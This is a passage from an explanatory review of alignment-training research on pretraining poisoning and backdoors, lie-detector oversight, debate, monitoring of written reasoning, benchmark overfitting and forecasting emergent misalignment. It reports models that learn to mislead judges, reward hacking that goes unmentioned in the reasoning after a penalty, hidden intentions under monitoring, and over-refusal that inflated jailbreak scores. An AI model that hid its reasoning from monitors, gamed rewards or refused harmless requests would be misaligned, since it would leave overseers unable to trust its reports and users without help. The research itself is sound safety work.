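where ε is the corrupted share and C and k depend on the model and how long it has trained. If k were 0.8, for example, cutting the share to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about six. Clean text teaches the same general skill that corrupted text impairs, so the two compete. Ordinary text without the trigger does not compete with a hidden response in this way.

Anthropic notes in its summary of the 250-document study that the planted behaviour was simple and low-stakes, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues also left open whether the planted behaviour survives later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining could survive clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and that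 it persisted more strongly as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

### When clean examples strengthen the effect

Dilution sometimes makes matters worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with a bird name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. When they asked general questions in Michael's name, the model answered in a nineteenth-century style only 8% of the time. After they added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the figure rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

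With only the old names, the style could have belonged to either Michael or questions about birds. The added examples had the same kind of question without the old names, so Michael became the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues show that a simple regression model produces the same effect.

The effect was smaller with reward hacking and inoculation prompting, in which the system prompt asks for the bad behaviour during training. After training only on reward-hacking examples with this prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with the prompt present, compared with 4.3% before training. Replacing 80% of the examples with normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt raised the rate with the inoculation prompt to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5%. The training sets were the same size, so the increase came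 from the contrast between the examples and not from extra training.

The type of clean data mattered. The rate was 6.0% when Clarke and colleagues used mathematics problems instead of normal answers to similar tasks, and 9.7% when they used general instructions. In the bird experiment, general instructions had no effect. These experiments used small models, and nearly all trained only adapters. The results show that a developer can't safely judge a set of examples without considering what else the model will train on, but they don't mean that clean data usually strengthens bad behaviour.

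Adding examples is therefore a reasonable way to fix a failure that appears on ordinary prompts, and larger models may need fewer of them. It works poorly when the failure depends on a condition that the examples leave out. That condition need not come from an attacker. For example, more conversations without tools would not have filled the gap that Kutasov and colleagues found in Claude 4's safety training. In Canale's experiment, the developer who knew the trigger needed at most 256 examples, but that number doesn't include the work of finding the trigger.

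## Oversight: who or what judges the behaviour being trained

A developer can correct only the failures that someone or something notices, as Canale's backdoor experiment showed. Labels, rewards and test scores have the same limit because each records a judge's opinion of an answer. If a judge misses one kind of wrong answer, collecting more labels from that judge only repeats the mistake, as happens with raters who prefer flattery.

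Reinforcement learning then makes the mistake more common. Wrong answers that the judge recognises score badly and become rare, so those that remain tend to be the ones the judge misses. Wen and colleagues found this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After a model was trained on human feedback, people with limited time to check its answers approved wrong ones more often, and the model had not become more accurate. Most arguments about such pressures are still qualitative, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which of them make a trait more common during training.

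### Sending suspect answers to a better judge

Having an expert check every answer would prevent many bad labels, but it costs too much. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a cheaper method called SOLiD at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. It works in four steps:

1. Train a lie detector on answers labelled truthful or deceptive. The detector is a probe on the activations at the model's middle layer.
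2. Run the detector on every answer in a set of preference data.
3. Send answers that score above a threshold to a costly, reliable judge, and the rest to a cheap judge whom a plausible lie can fool.
4. Turn the judges' scores into comparisons, then use these for imitation training, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

The detector is not used after the labelling, so reinforcement learning does not directly reward the model for changing its activations to evade detection.

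The researchers used a dataset of 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and simulated both judges. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that passed the detector scored 2, and a lie that it flagged scored −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lie that passes then beats the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie does so 12% of the time. If the detector catches a share q of the lies,

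share of comparisons that lies win = 0.12q + 0.73(1 − q).

By that calculation, lies win about 36% of comparisons when the detector catches 60% of lies, and 13% when it catches 99%. But lies the detector misses still win nearly three quarters of the time, and a reward model that learns to recognise them will steer the language model towards them.

With a detector that caught 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% from one with 405 billion. So many lies could remain because the 99% was the detection rate for lies already in the dataset, and the answers that the models wrote after training can differ from those. The comparisons also taught some lying directly. By the formula above, about one in eight of the answers that the model first learned to imitate was a lie.

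When the lie detector caught more lies, the reward model had a weaker preference for undetected ones, and the language model ended up more honest. The improvement with model size was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. With detectors that caught 80% or fewer, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly because they had learned the detector's mistake better. Hollinsworth and colleagues explain that larger models were still less deceptive overall because they lied less after the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning began.

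A detector also has to avoid flagging honest answers. The table shows, for each training dataset, how many it flagged when set to catch 90% of lies. TrueFalseFacts is a set of 612 simple statements.

| Detector's training data | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the answers | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

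Among 100,000 honest answers, the costly judge would have to review 300 in the best case and up to 67,000 in the worst, and the worst case would remove most of the saving. A detector trained on text from other models also flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers at high catch rates. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to prioritise varied, representative training data for the detector over scale. A small set of examples that improves the detector can affect every label it later assigns.

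Another version drops the costly judge and gives every flagged answer a negative score. It left a similar 10% to 20% of answers deceptive and undetected when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. This held even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of an 8-billion-parameter model's honest answers. However, the researchers did not measure how rejecting so many honest answers affected the model's other abilities.

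The experiments were also easier than real labelling. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, whereas most real pairs are less clear-cut. A language model could also have caught every lie by reading the conversation, so the results provide little evidence about lies that depend on information the judge cannot see.

### Weaker judges and stronger models

SOLiD assumes that a reliable judge exists at some price. There may be no such judge for a model that knows more than anyone available to check it. Researchers have studied this problem mainly by training strong models on labels from weaker ones and by having models argue in front of a weak judge.

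Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried the first in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a small model's labels, including its mistakes, to train a much larger model, and measured

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80% would give a recovered gap of 75%. A student can outperform its supervisor because it often already knows the task, and the labels mainly show it which task to do.

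On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. This required an extra term in the training objective that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, so the gain over ordinary training came from the objective and not from better data. Training on a weaker model's labels worked much less well for predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment training. On that task, ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weaker model and a stronger one trained on correct labels.

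Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the second approach in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that a model trained to win would learn to tell the truth. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found more mixed results when the judge was weaker than the debaters but had the same information.

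More recent work gives weak judges other kinds of help. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, for reward hacking in coding tasks. Reading o3-mini's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, worked far better than watching only its actions and outputs. SOLiD's detectors read the model's own activations and tended to become more accurate as models grew.

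The experiment on an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint also had a weaker model working on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which chose the training data, scores 156 on Epoch AI's capability index, and the checkpoint scores 158. Chen and colleagues present this as an early test of whether a current model could help align its successor. But the capability gap is much smaller than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and an automated audit scored each attempt, so the experiment is only weak evidence about large gaps.

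In all these cases except weak-to-strong training, the weak judge had access to something the strong model produced, such as an opponent's arguments, written reasoning or activations. With this information, a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model, but only while the information still reflects what the model is doing.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google found out by accident what can happen to written reasoning when training penalises what it reveals. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The run was small and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

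- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Hacking probably rose by about a quarter during the run, but anyone judging by the model's reasoning would have concluded that it fell by more than half. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46.

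A simple calculation shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose that a shortcut earns a reward g, that the penalty is c, and that the judge notices the shortcut with probability q. Then

expected reward from a shortcut = g − cq.

Suppose, for illustration, that g = 1 and c = 1, so a shortcut earns 1 if the judge misses it and 0 if the judge detects it. An honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. If the judge detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model discusses openly and 20% of those it does not, an open shortcut earns 0.1 on average and a silent one earns 0.8. Training then removes the open shortcuts, but the silent ones still earn more than honest work. Honest work would earn more only if the judge detected more than half of the silent shortcuts. Collecting more prompts would not change any of these numbers.

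Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training signal. Hacking-related words stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But it was a single small run, and other models and penalties may respond differently. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

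OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar pattern in an experiment. In *CoT Monitoring*, adding a monitor that read the models' reasoning to the reward made the models more capable and better aligned when optimisation was light. With more optimisation, they learned to hide their intentions while continuing to hack. As with the reward models of Gao and colleagues, a short run can therefore make a training signal look safer than it is.

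Keeping the reasoning out of the reward may not protect it completely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a developer might use the reasoning to find flaws in training tasks, fix them and train again. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose reasoning reveals less. The paper also raises a concern about training that rewards only final results. When people wrote or rated nearly all the training data, the data favoured text that people could follow, but a reward for correct results does not.

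A developer can also train a model's reasoning to be more informative about its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar and Bakker, 2026) adds a training stage that maximises the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much each reveals about the other. The stage needs no labels. In three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, it restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and it also helped models without that problem. OpenAI's confessions method uses a separate report from the model instead of its reasoning, and rewards that report only for honesty.

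Developers may not know how exposed a model is to this problem. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Scoring a method on one test

Choosing the method that scores best on a test can have a similar effect to training on the test. Chen and colleagues normally had their automated researchers improve scores on three to five tests at once. To see whether this mattered, they had one team of agents work on prompt injection with a single test. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that test. It made the model slightly worse on one prompt injection test the team had not worked on (−11.9% of the headroom) and barely better on another (2.0%).

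They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different test. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, of which 405 were trained, scored and accepted. On its team's test, the median agent's best method closed 69% of the headroom for HarmBench, 24% for JailbreakBench and 79% for StrongREJECT. On the three refusal tests that each team had not seen, the winning methods changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The many attempts raised the scores on the teams' own tests but did not make the models safer in general.

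Models could also score better on the jailbreak tests by refusing more. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused too much over-refusal. The rejected methods scored better than the accepted ones on two of the tests, closing 80% of the headroom on HarmBench, compared with 29%, and 95% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43%. One rejected method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum for acceptance was 58%. Without the over-refusal limit, the agents' search would have favoured models that refuse almost everything.

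Using several tests helps but doesn't remove the limit. Chen and colleagues took methods from four points in the rankings for two failures, deception and prompt injection, and scored each with Petri, the automated audit, on which lower scores are safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the top method 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores in the same order were 8.7, 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and moving from there to the top added little.

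One explanation is that the tests no longer provided useful new information by that point. Another is that small models trained for half an hour could not become much safer. Four methods for each failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations, or to rule out slow improvement that the audit was too noisy to detect.

### Judging the data before training

All of these judges examine a model's answers. A judge could instead read the training data and predict how a model trained on it will behave, which would let a developer fix the data before training a misaligned model on it. This is difficult because a narrow flaw in the examples sometimes causes much broader misbehaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

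*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability across 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. For each combination, the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will clearly increase the failure, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. Each failure is measured with 200 multiple-choice questions.

Leading language models did poorly when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability. The researchers scored them by how often they gave a higher risk to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models that forecast the effects on themselves scored 0.45.

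A more structured forecaster reached 0.80. It combines four quantities, all available before training:

log-odds of the failure = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b.

Here α is how often the failure increased in earlier experiments, γ is how consistently the data encourages it, B is how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour of any kind, and b is how often the model already shows the failure. A language model reads the dataset to estimate γ and B, and the weights come from results on weaker models and other datasets. The forecaster relied mostly on B, which fits the idea that broad misbehaviour comes more from a general tendency in the data than from its topic. Forecasts improved steeply at first with more training cases (each one model, one dataset and one failure), but the improvement levelled off by about 1,000 cases.

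Chen, Lee and colleagues then curated 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter, using the forecasts to remove suspect examples. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered data caused the least additional misalignment in all four models tested, with a tie in one. Removing half of the conversations at random usually did worse than removing none. But filtering had mixed results compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

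The advantage was also unclear in open-ended conversations. In Petri audits of GPT-4.1, the filtered data raised the misalignment score by 0.09 and the full data raised it by 0.13, a difference within the margin of error. The forecaster had learned from multiple-choice results, which may miss some behaviour that the audits measure. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether such forecasts would work for larger datasets or reinforcement learning.
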